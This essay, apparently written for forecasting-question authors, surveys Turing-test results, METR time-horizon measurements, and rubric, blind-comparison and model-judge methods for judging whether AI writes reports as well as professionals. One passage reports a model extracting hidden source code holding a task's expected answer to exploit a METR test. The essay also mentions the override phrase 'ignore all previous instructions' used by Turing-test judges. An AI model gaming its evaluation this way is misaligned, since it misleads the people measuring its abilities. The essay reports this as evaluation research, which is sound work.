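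Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is about a different test, and Manifold borrows its definition for the market *AGI When?*. "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all judges and human participants have expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the human participants do their best to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible report of such a test, if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

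The pass rule is lenient compared with the other conditions, but its difficulty depends on the number of human participants, which the criteria leave open. With five, only half the judges have to rank the AI as more human than at least one of them. The other half can all rank it as the least human of the six, although a judge guessing at random would do so only one time in six. With one human participant, the rule is much stricter, because half the judges must rank the AI as more human than that person.

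The median Metaculus forecast for this question moved from 4 December 2028 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 in October 2025, when the middle half of the probability lay between November 2026 and October 2033. Forecasters were more confident about the Kurzweil and Kapor bet. On Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 525 of them gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the bet's rules before 2030, whereas a median of May 2029 implies not much more than a 50% chance by then.

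Some of the difference may come from the judges, since Metaculus requires them to be AI experts and the bet does not. The bet also provides for a final test in 2029, while nobody has to run the test that Metaculus describes.

### Shorter tests

Most actual Turing tests have been much shorter. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online test in which each judge talked to a single partner. Judges took the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), which used five-minute conversations, the figures were 54% and 67%.

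A judge who talks to only one partner can compare a machine only with a general idea of a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, therefore used Turing's original format, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and then decides which is the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

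*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention.

| Machine | Judges | Time | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Undergraduates | 5 minutes | 69% |
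| GPT-4.5 with persona | Prolific | 5 minutes | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | Undergraduates | 5 minutes | 45% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | Prolific | 5 minutes | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | Both groups | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | Both groups | 5 minutes | 38% |
| ELIZA | Both groups | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with persona | Prolific | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | Prolific | 15 minutes | 56% |
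| ELIZA | Prolific | 15 minutes | 17% |

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a longer test in Finnish, with games of 30 to 100 minutes. They expected GPT-5.2 to fail, because models are trained on less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

The researchers counted this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. Such a rule makes small tests easier to pass. With only 36 judges, the result is also consistent with a true accuracy of about two-thirds, which a larger test would have detected. Criteria can avoid the problem by setting a minimum number of judges, or by requiring evidence that accuracy is below a stated limit such as 55%.

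### Duration, expertise and hostile questions

The length of a test in minutes is a poor measure of how much text a judge sees. Half of the five-minute conversations had eight messages or fewer, the judge wrote about half of the messages, and each message was limited to 300 characters. A typical judge therefore saw no more than about 200 words from the machine. The Finnish games lasted far longer, but participants answered other people's questions while they judged, and the median judge asked only five questions. Two hours at the pace of the 15-minute test would produce up to about 4,700 words from each candidate, about as long as some research papers. Criteria that specify a word count would be easier to compare with the Direct Approach.

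The evidence that longer tests are harder for machines is weak. The best comparison is LLaMA-3.1, which had the same persona prompt in the five-minute and 15-minute tests with Prolific participants. Judges chose it as the human 65% of the time in the shorter test and 56% in the longer one, but each test had about 150 games, so the difference could be chance. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the five-minute games and found no simple relationship between length and accuracy. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports no significant effect of length on people's ability to recognise AI-generated group discussions. All of these conversations were much shorter than two hours.

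More text helps only if judges read the evidence correctly. In 23 assessments in the Finnish test, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. The model was usually the one writing colloquially, and two of these assessments were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Sempere expected these errors, and a judge who makes them can become more confident in the wrong answer as the conversation continues.

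Studies disagree about whether knowing about AI helps judges. In the 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games did better. In the later side-by-side tests, Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowledge or chatbot use. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. But these judges were members of the public who rated their own knowledge, not experts in how AI fails. Jones and Bergen listed as future work tests with experts and tests lasting an hour or more. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a machine would do under the Metaculus rules.

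Judges also rarely tried hard to expose the machine. In 61% of the five-minute games, they made small talk. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few used these methods, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Experts would be more likely to try them. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a stricter test in which AI deceived people less easily, but that test changed several conditions at once, including the duration and the choice of participants.

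*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) notes that a judge in a live test can adapt the questions to the answers, while someone who reads a text afterwards has only the text itself. A machine that convinces a judge it is human through two hours of hostile questions has therefore passed a different test from one whose report readers cannot tell from human reports.

A model that passes with human judges can fail when software does the judging. On the transcripts that Hager and colleagues used, the original human judges had been right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time. The persona prompt misled people and language models but had little effect on GPTZero. The Metaculus criteria don't mention such tools. The Kurzweil and Kapor rules appear to exclude them, because they require human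 judges and define a human as someone whose intelligence is not enhanced by machines, including external computers.

### Imitation and quality

All of these tests measure whether judges can tell who wrote a text, not how good the text is. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor expected that a machine would have to communicate at least as competently as a person to pass. But a machine can also fail because it writes too well. In Jones and Bergen's tests, not knowing something was one of the best clues that a writer was human, and typos were a sign of human authorship in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The model in the Finnish test was given instructions that would produce a bad report if an analyst followed them: to seem believable instead of intelligent or helpful, to leave some sentences incomplete, and to avoid balanced arguments and textbook structure.

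A capable model can also fail because of how a company trained it. Jones and Bergen note that a model without a prompt would fail by admitting that it is an AI. An expert judge could ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon and recognise the standard refusal. Somebody has to prepare a model to pretend to be human for either of the two-hour tests, so a machine may first pass long after models have the necessary ability.

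A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by a group that defined human-level AI by an adversarial Turing test, similarly says that judges might still be able to identify AI after it has transformed the economy. It adds that an AI could pass the test and have little economic effect, for example because of regulation or high costs.

A model can be recognisable because it seems too human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have identified the model 73% of the time. By Barnett and Besiroglu's standard, the model was easy to distinguish from people. Jones and Bergen still count the result as a pass, because some people also seem more human than others, and a machine only has to seem more human than most. Both positions are reasonable, but they give opposite answers to a question that asks whether judges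 can "distinguish" a model from a person. Resolution criteria should specify whether a score far above 50% counts as a pass.

A question about imitation, such as the Manifold market on Scott Alexander's blog, should test whether judges can tell the model's text from the person's. For professional reports, judges need to say which text is better. A model could then pass even if every judge recognised its style, provided they did not mark it down for being a machine.

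## Choosing long tasks over short ones

A model that writes better one-page summaries than a professional may still be unable to write a market study. A question that compares their writing therefore has to specify how long the task is, and "long" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of length

A writing task can be long because it requires a lot of reading, a lot of writing, or a lot of a skilled person's time, or because its later parts depend heavily on earlier ones. A six-week market study is long in all four ways, but a task can also be long in almost only one, as in the following examples. The times are rough guesses for someone with ordinary office software.

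| Task | Text read | Text produced | Skilled person's time | Dependence between parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the clause on governing law from 2,000 pages of contracts | 1 million words | One sentence | 5 minutes | None |
| Send 1,000 customers a reminder letter based on a template | One page and a list of names | 200,000 words | 15 minutes | None |
| Invent a six-word slogan for a bank | One page | Six words | A week | Very little |
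| Explain the cost of a loan in eight sentences, each using the figure from the one before | One paragraph | 150 words | 15 minutes | Every sentence |

A search function can find a clause in a document, and mail-merge software can write a batch of letters. A slogan may take a copywriter a week because they reject hundreds of candidates, but ten copywriters could share that work. By contrast, in an explanation of a loan, one wrong figure makes every later sentence wrong.

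Forecasting questions often specify only one kind of length. Questions about context length, or about the reading test QuALITY, concern the text a model reads. Barnett and Besiroglu's k-performance is an amount of text produced. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures tasks by the time people need, but it also requires that the parts depend on each other to some extent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a text of 10 million words isn't a long task either, because many people could divide it among themselves. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The equivalent in writing is a report in which a fact found while writing the fifth chapter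 undermines the second.

### Why question writers move to longer tasks

Once the best models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. Short tasks saturate early. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the length of programming task that successive models could complete, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 3 hours in August 2025. A half-hour task would have looked ambitious when GPT-4 came out, but it was within reach 21 months later.

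Short tasks also leave out much of what makes professional writing difficult. A writer can produce a 200-word product description without an outline or a second draft, and a text that short has few opportunities for contradiction. If any statement in a text could contradict any other, a text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep consistent. A memo with 20 statements has 190 pairs, while a report with 200 has 19,900, about a hundred times as many.

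Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with a task's length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of writing tasks, a question writer gains little by replacing a 5-minute task with a 20-minute one.

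### How small errors add up

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is then

P(success) = pⁿ

A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it got 99.9% of its steps right, it would complete the 100-step task 90% of the time. Reducing the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at about the same success rate.

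Compounding a per-step error rate is misleading for writing because writers can correct their errors. If a model that gets 99% of steps right finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Many errors, such as a clumsy phrase, also do no harm beyond their own sentence. But a wrong estimate of a market's size affects every forecast and recommendation that relies on it, and the later the writer notices the error, the more text they have to change.

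The simple model can also be too optimistic. A language model bases what it writes next on the text so far, including its own mistakes, so one error may make the next more likely.

Models have become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and by the newer o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

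### Other explanations for failure

Accumulated errors are only one of several possible causes, and a question writer needs to know which one applies. The table lists some of them, each with a change to a report-writing task that would help identify it. If a change greatly improves the report, the corresponding cause probably contributes.

| Possible cause | Change to the task |
|---|---|
| Random errors accumulate | Give the model several rounds of revision |
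| The model's own earlier text leads it astray | Replace its first chapters with a person's and compare the rest |
| The model plans its time and effort badly | Supply an outline with a word count for each part |
| The task requires judgement that the instructions don't spell out | Write much more detailed instructions |
| The task requires specialist knowledge | Supply the reference works a specialist would use |
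| The model loses track of material outside its context | Shorten the source material or provide a system for taking notes |

Several of these causes may result from how models are trained. Short tasks are cheaper to create, and a company can run more of them with the same amount of computing, so models have probably been trained much less on long ones.

Some evidence suggests that judgement matters. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in a newer test, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful.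 Specialist knowledge is a less convincing explanation for METR's results, since models know a great deal about programming and machine learning.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. It isn't the time a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Their examples range from identifying a file's type from its name, which takes a person 3 seconds, to speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes 8 hours.

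They calculated the horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.
2. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task had a continuous score, they set the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance.
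3. They fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time people need, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines with length. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

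Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. The table compares its curve with the simple error model, in which the risk of a fatal error is constant for every minute of the task.

| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 20 hours | 20% | 3% |
| 40 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

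If the risk of error were constant throughout a task, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Measured success rates fall more gradually with task length, so the gap between the horizons is wider. Models also do better on very long tasks than a constant risk would imply given their 50% horizon. This may be because they correct some of their mistakes, or because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A "50% horizon" for written reports could similarly mean that a model reliably writes half of the reports of that length and always fails at the others.

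### How precise the 2026 figures are

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number lasting at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. The estimates became more precise, but not enough to keep up with new models. Lee reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its limits were. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

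A forecaster can convert that uncertainty into time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that horizons double about every 4.3 months. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is about two and a half doublings above the 12-hour estimate, or 10 to 11 months of progress. The lower end is about one and a quarter doublings below it, or 5 to 6 months. A question about when a model's horizon will exceed 40 hours could therefore resolve several months early or late because of measurement error alone.

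The human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, treating human times as estimates instead of exact values. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of progress is better established than any particular model's horizon.

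A different method can be much more sensitive to the human baseline. A comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a horizon based on where a model's success curve crosses the human curve. If well-motivated professionals did about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's did, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this method would be only 35.9 minutes.

Some models also cheat on tests. METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A written task has a similar weakness if a model can find the original report online and paraphrase it.

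METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for question writers in its title. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

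### Beyond software

METR measures its time horizon mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can write a report that takes a person 12 hours. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

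Even within software, the horizon depends on whose working time is used to measure the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it, and the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour report in METR's sense is therefore one that a capable newcomer could write in two hours, even if someone who has followed the industry for years might need 20 minutes.

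Data from AI companies show lower success rates on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures would reach 50% at a little over two hours. The type of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

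The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Some of the gap may come from the difference in speed between newcomers and experienced staff, if the companies estimated task lengths for people who already knew the work. The rest is probably because METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring.

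Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* makes the more basic objection that time doesn't measure difficulty. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Commenters replied that METR had found a regular trend, which can be useful for prediction even without a theory of difficulty. The objection is weaker when a question compares reports of one kind, written from similar instructions, but it is a good reason not to apply a time horizon measured on programming tasks to fiction.

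### Long written work

Recent results on written work show that models struggle with some short texts and are improving at long assignments. These results don't isolate the effect of length, because none of the tests below varies text length while keeping everything else the same.

Professional assignments provide the most relevant evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2, an OpenAI test built on longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor while producing 22% fewer tokens. The article also covers Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark in which a model must find facts in several documents and apply them in a piece of legal work. On the main measure, a single material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero. Astra passed more than twice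 as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

Such a rule penalises length directly. If a model had a 1% chance of making a fatal error on each page, it would pass 95% of the time with a 5-page document and 74% of the time with a 30-page one, even though its pages were equally good. A client may want this standard for a legal opinion, but it would make little sense for a novel.

Other results show that a task can be hard for models without being long. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes an informal experiment in which she gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to continue it. They wrote better when she told them to predict what came next than when she told them to write, because a request to write produced affected prose. The task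 requires reading a lot of text but writing only one scene. If a model's prose makes it fail at a single scene, its failure at a whole novel provides little evidence about whether it can sustain a plot.

To measure the effect of length, a researcher could commission reports of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words on the same subjects from both models and people. Judges would read some reports in full and only extracts from others. If the models fell further behind people as length increased on full reports but not on extracts, the problem would lie in structure and consistency. If the models' extracts from later chapters were worse than those from earlier ones, the quality of their writing would be declining as the report went on.

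### What long tasks cost

Long tasks are expensive to collect, so tests contain few of them. The tasks behind METR's original time horizon mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and in February METR (2026) wrote that it needed much longer ones. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and evaluated it on five tasks, one of which was a collection of rated conceptual arguments.

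Testing a model on only a few reports gives unreliable results. A model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on 20 reports, a range that would shrink to about 43% to 57% on 200. Testing for high reliability requires even more material. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks.

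Human baselines account for much of the cost of long tasks. If three professionals each wrote 20 reports that took 40 hours apiece, they would work 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' study combined. The same number of half-hour reports would take 30 hours. Some of the work will be wasted. In the study's two collections that contained the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

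Long tasks are also harder to grade. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, which isn't possible for the quality of an argument, and it found that models did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole. At 250 words a minute, a judge needs 40 minutes to read 10,000 words once, before checking any figures. Tired judges may skim, in which case the test no longer measures consistency, which was the reason for choosing a long text.

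Using long tasks delays the resolution of a question. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, even with automatic scoring, and it skips some models. A test with commissioned reports and human judges would take months. The model would probably have a successor by the time the results appeared, so the criteria should state whether the outcome depends on the date of the model's release, the test or the publication of the results.

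### Choosing a task and building a ladder

Because of these drawbacks, a question writer should choose a task for the ability it requires and make it only as long as needed to test that ability.

Question writers need to decide which ability the question is about. "Writing long reports" is too vague, because it could mean keeping figures consistent, developing an argument over several chapters, choosing what to leave out, or revising a draft after criticism. Each of these needs a different task.

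A test should use the shortest task that requires the ability being measured. To test whether a model keeps its figures consistent, a 3,000-word report with a dozen connected estimates may be enough. A professional could write it in a day, and a judge could check it in an hour. A 200-page study would test the same ability, but it would take many times the work and would also test stamina, research skills and access to sources. However, a task is too short if a model can pass by writing each part separately.

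Before publishing the question, its author should run the best available models on about ten examples and read the results to see whether and why they fail. If the models already succeed, the question is too easy. If they fail because they can't open a database or because their prose is irritating, the question will resolve when somebody fixes that problem, even if the models still can't write a consistent report. The changes listed earlier, such as supplying an outline or allowing more revision, help identify the cause.

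**Ask about several lengths.** A set of questions about the same kind of work at increasing lengths forms a ladder. For market research, it could look like this:

| Task | Skilled person's time | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supplied set of sales figures on one page | 30 minutes | None |
| Compare three competitors, using supplied documents | 2 hours | Choosing what matters |
| Write a five-year forecast with supporting arguments | 8 hours | Conclusions that depend on earlier estimates |
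| Write a full study, find the sources and revise it after a client's comments | 40 hours | Planning and revision |

The shortest task starts at 30 minutes because Fithian found that AI difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Each later task takes four or five times as long as the one before. If horizons for writing doubled every 4.3 months, as they have for software, models would reach each new task length about nine or ten months after the last. That pace is only an assumption for writing, and this series of tasks would test it. The shorter tasks would also expose faults in the rules before anyone paid for the 40-hour reports.

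All rungs should use the same standard of success and the same type of judge, or the differences between them will reflect more than task length. Each rung also needs its own resolution. A model may pass the 8-hour task and fail the 2-hour one, perhaps because it forecasts well but emphasises the wrong competitors. A rule that automatically counted the shorter task as passed would hide that failure.

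## Graded writing tasks and the human standard

Testing whether a model writes reports as well as a professional requires grading the reports. The grader can be an expert, a member of the public or another language model, and can either check each report against a list of requirements or compare it with another text. Most of these methods can rank models without any human writing. A question about human-level writing must therefore specify both a grading method and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task.

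### Rubrics

A rubric lists the requirements for a good answer, such as "states the size of the market in 2025". The grader receives the task, the rubric and the text, and decides whether the text meets each requirement. The result is either the share of requirements met or a single pass/fail grade for the whole text.

A model can meet a much higher share of grading criteria than the share of tasks it passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a test called GDP.pdf in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents, and a model judge applies 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 51% of the tasks. A forecasting question about "a score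 of 90%" would therefore have to specify whether the score is the share of criteria met or the share of tasks passed.

Rubrics make graders more consistent, but they cover only what their writers anticipated. A report can meet every requirement and still be tedious or badly organised. A longer report also has more chances to meet the requirements. Artificial Analysis uses a length-adjusted score on HealthBench, a medical test.

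The instructions to graders can also leave gaps. In AA-Briefcase, the company's test of office work, the model judge checks whether citations are present, specific and well formed. It is not given the cited external sources, so it does not check whether they support the text, and a convincing invented source could pass.

A rubric score also doesn't include a human baseline. If a model meets 80% of the requirements, professionals might meet 70% or 95%, and we can't know which until some of them have done the same tasks and been graded with the same rubric.

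### Blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, a grader reads two unlabelled texts written for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Nobody has to list in advance what makes a report good. If a model wrote one text and a professional wrote the other, a natural threshold for human-level performance is a 50% win rate for the model over many comparisons.

Removing a model's name from a document doesn't always hide who wrote it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed models' names from files but left the style and content unchanged, then had experts compare the documents with ones by professionals. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name. Experts with strong opinions about AI could have acted on these clues.

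Appearance also affects the result. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points after the researchers told it to check its layout, avoid unusual characters and keep its text concise, and let it choose the best of several drafts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint files, and much lower win rates for plain text. The site says layout and visual design probably influenced the graders. The files in each format also came from different occupations and kinds of task, so layout may explain only part of the gap. Still, judges for a question about writing should probably read plain text in a uniform format.

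Experts often disagree about which document is better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of verdicts as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if only one grader declared a tie, and no agreement if the graders chose different documents. Average agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Careless or undecided judges pull the win rate towards 50%, which makes a weak model look closer to parity with humans than it is. Suppose a model wins 20% of the comparisons that judges make carefully, and judges guess on the rest. If they guess half the time, the model's win rate is 35%, and if they guess 80% of the time, it is 44%. A forecasting question with a 50% threshold should therefore include some pairs in which one text is clearly worse, and exclude judges who often choose the worse text.

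### Public voting and Elo ratings

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena turns the votes into a ranking for each type of task. Betting markets use the text ranking, called the Text Arena, to settle questions about which company has the best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 was first on 7 July 2026. Google was seventh and OpenAI tenth.

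Rankings of this kind usually rely on Elo ratings, a system from chess. It gives each competitor a number, chosen so that the differences between numbers match the results of the comparisons as closely as possible. The expected share of wins for competitor A against competitor B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins |
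|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change them, so a rating of 1,500 has no meaning until somebody fixes one point on the scale. The formula also assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. This can fail for writing, because some readers may prefer a plain style and others an ornate one.

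The Text Arena only compares models with each other, so first place shows that users prefer one model's answers to the others', not how those answers compare with a person's. The organisers could add human answers, but users expect a reply in seconds and a person would take much longer to write one. Public voting also suits short texts better than long ones, since few visitors will read two 10,000-word reports and check their figures before voting.

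### Model judges

A model judge receives the same material as a human grader and returns the same kind of verdict. Its main advantage is that it is cheaper. The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, so using human graders to test every new model is expensive.

The researchers trained a grader based on GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with the experts'. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than they agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less when it assessed strong models from OpenAI, its own developer. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. Even a small bias can push a model over a threshold if it is already close. If a judge wrongly gives a model 1 in 10 of the comparisons it should lose, a true win rate of 45% becomes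 50.5%.

To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of judges from three companies. In AA-Briefcase, either Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash decides each comparison. Such a panel can't remove a preference that all three models share, such as one for model-written prose. A shared preference matters little when ranking models, because every competitor benefits, but it could decide a comparison between models and people.

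Resolution criteria should require either human judges or a model judge first tested on pairs of human and AI texts that experts have graded. They should also name the exact version of any model judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value of AI work with a single small judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which receives a rubric that the competing model doesn't. A different judge with different instructions could give a different result for the same documents.

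### GDPval as an anchor

GDPval is the best-known comparison between models and professionals. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product that a professional made in response. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional 404 minutes on average.

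For the main results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation graded each attempt against the professional's work. The table gives three of the published results. The December figure comes from Buntz's *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), and the April figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

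| Date of publication | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

A question that defined human level as 50% wins or ties on GDPval would have resolved yes within about three months of the benchmark's publication. That would not necessarily have meant that models had reached human level at writing reports, because many of the tasks require spreadsheets, slides, audio or drawings, including a diagram of a band's equipment on stage. A model can improve its score considerably without becoming a better writer, and in the 2025 results all models had low win rates on plain text.

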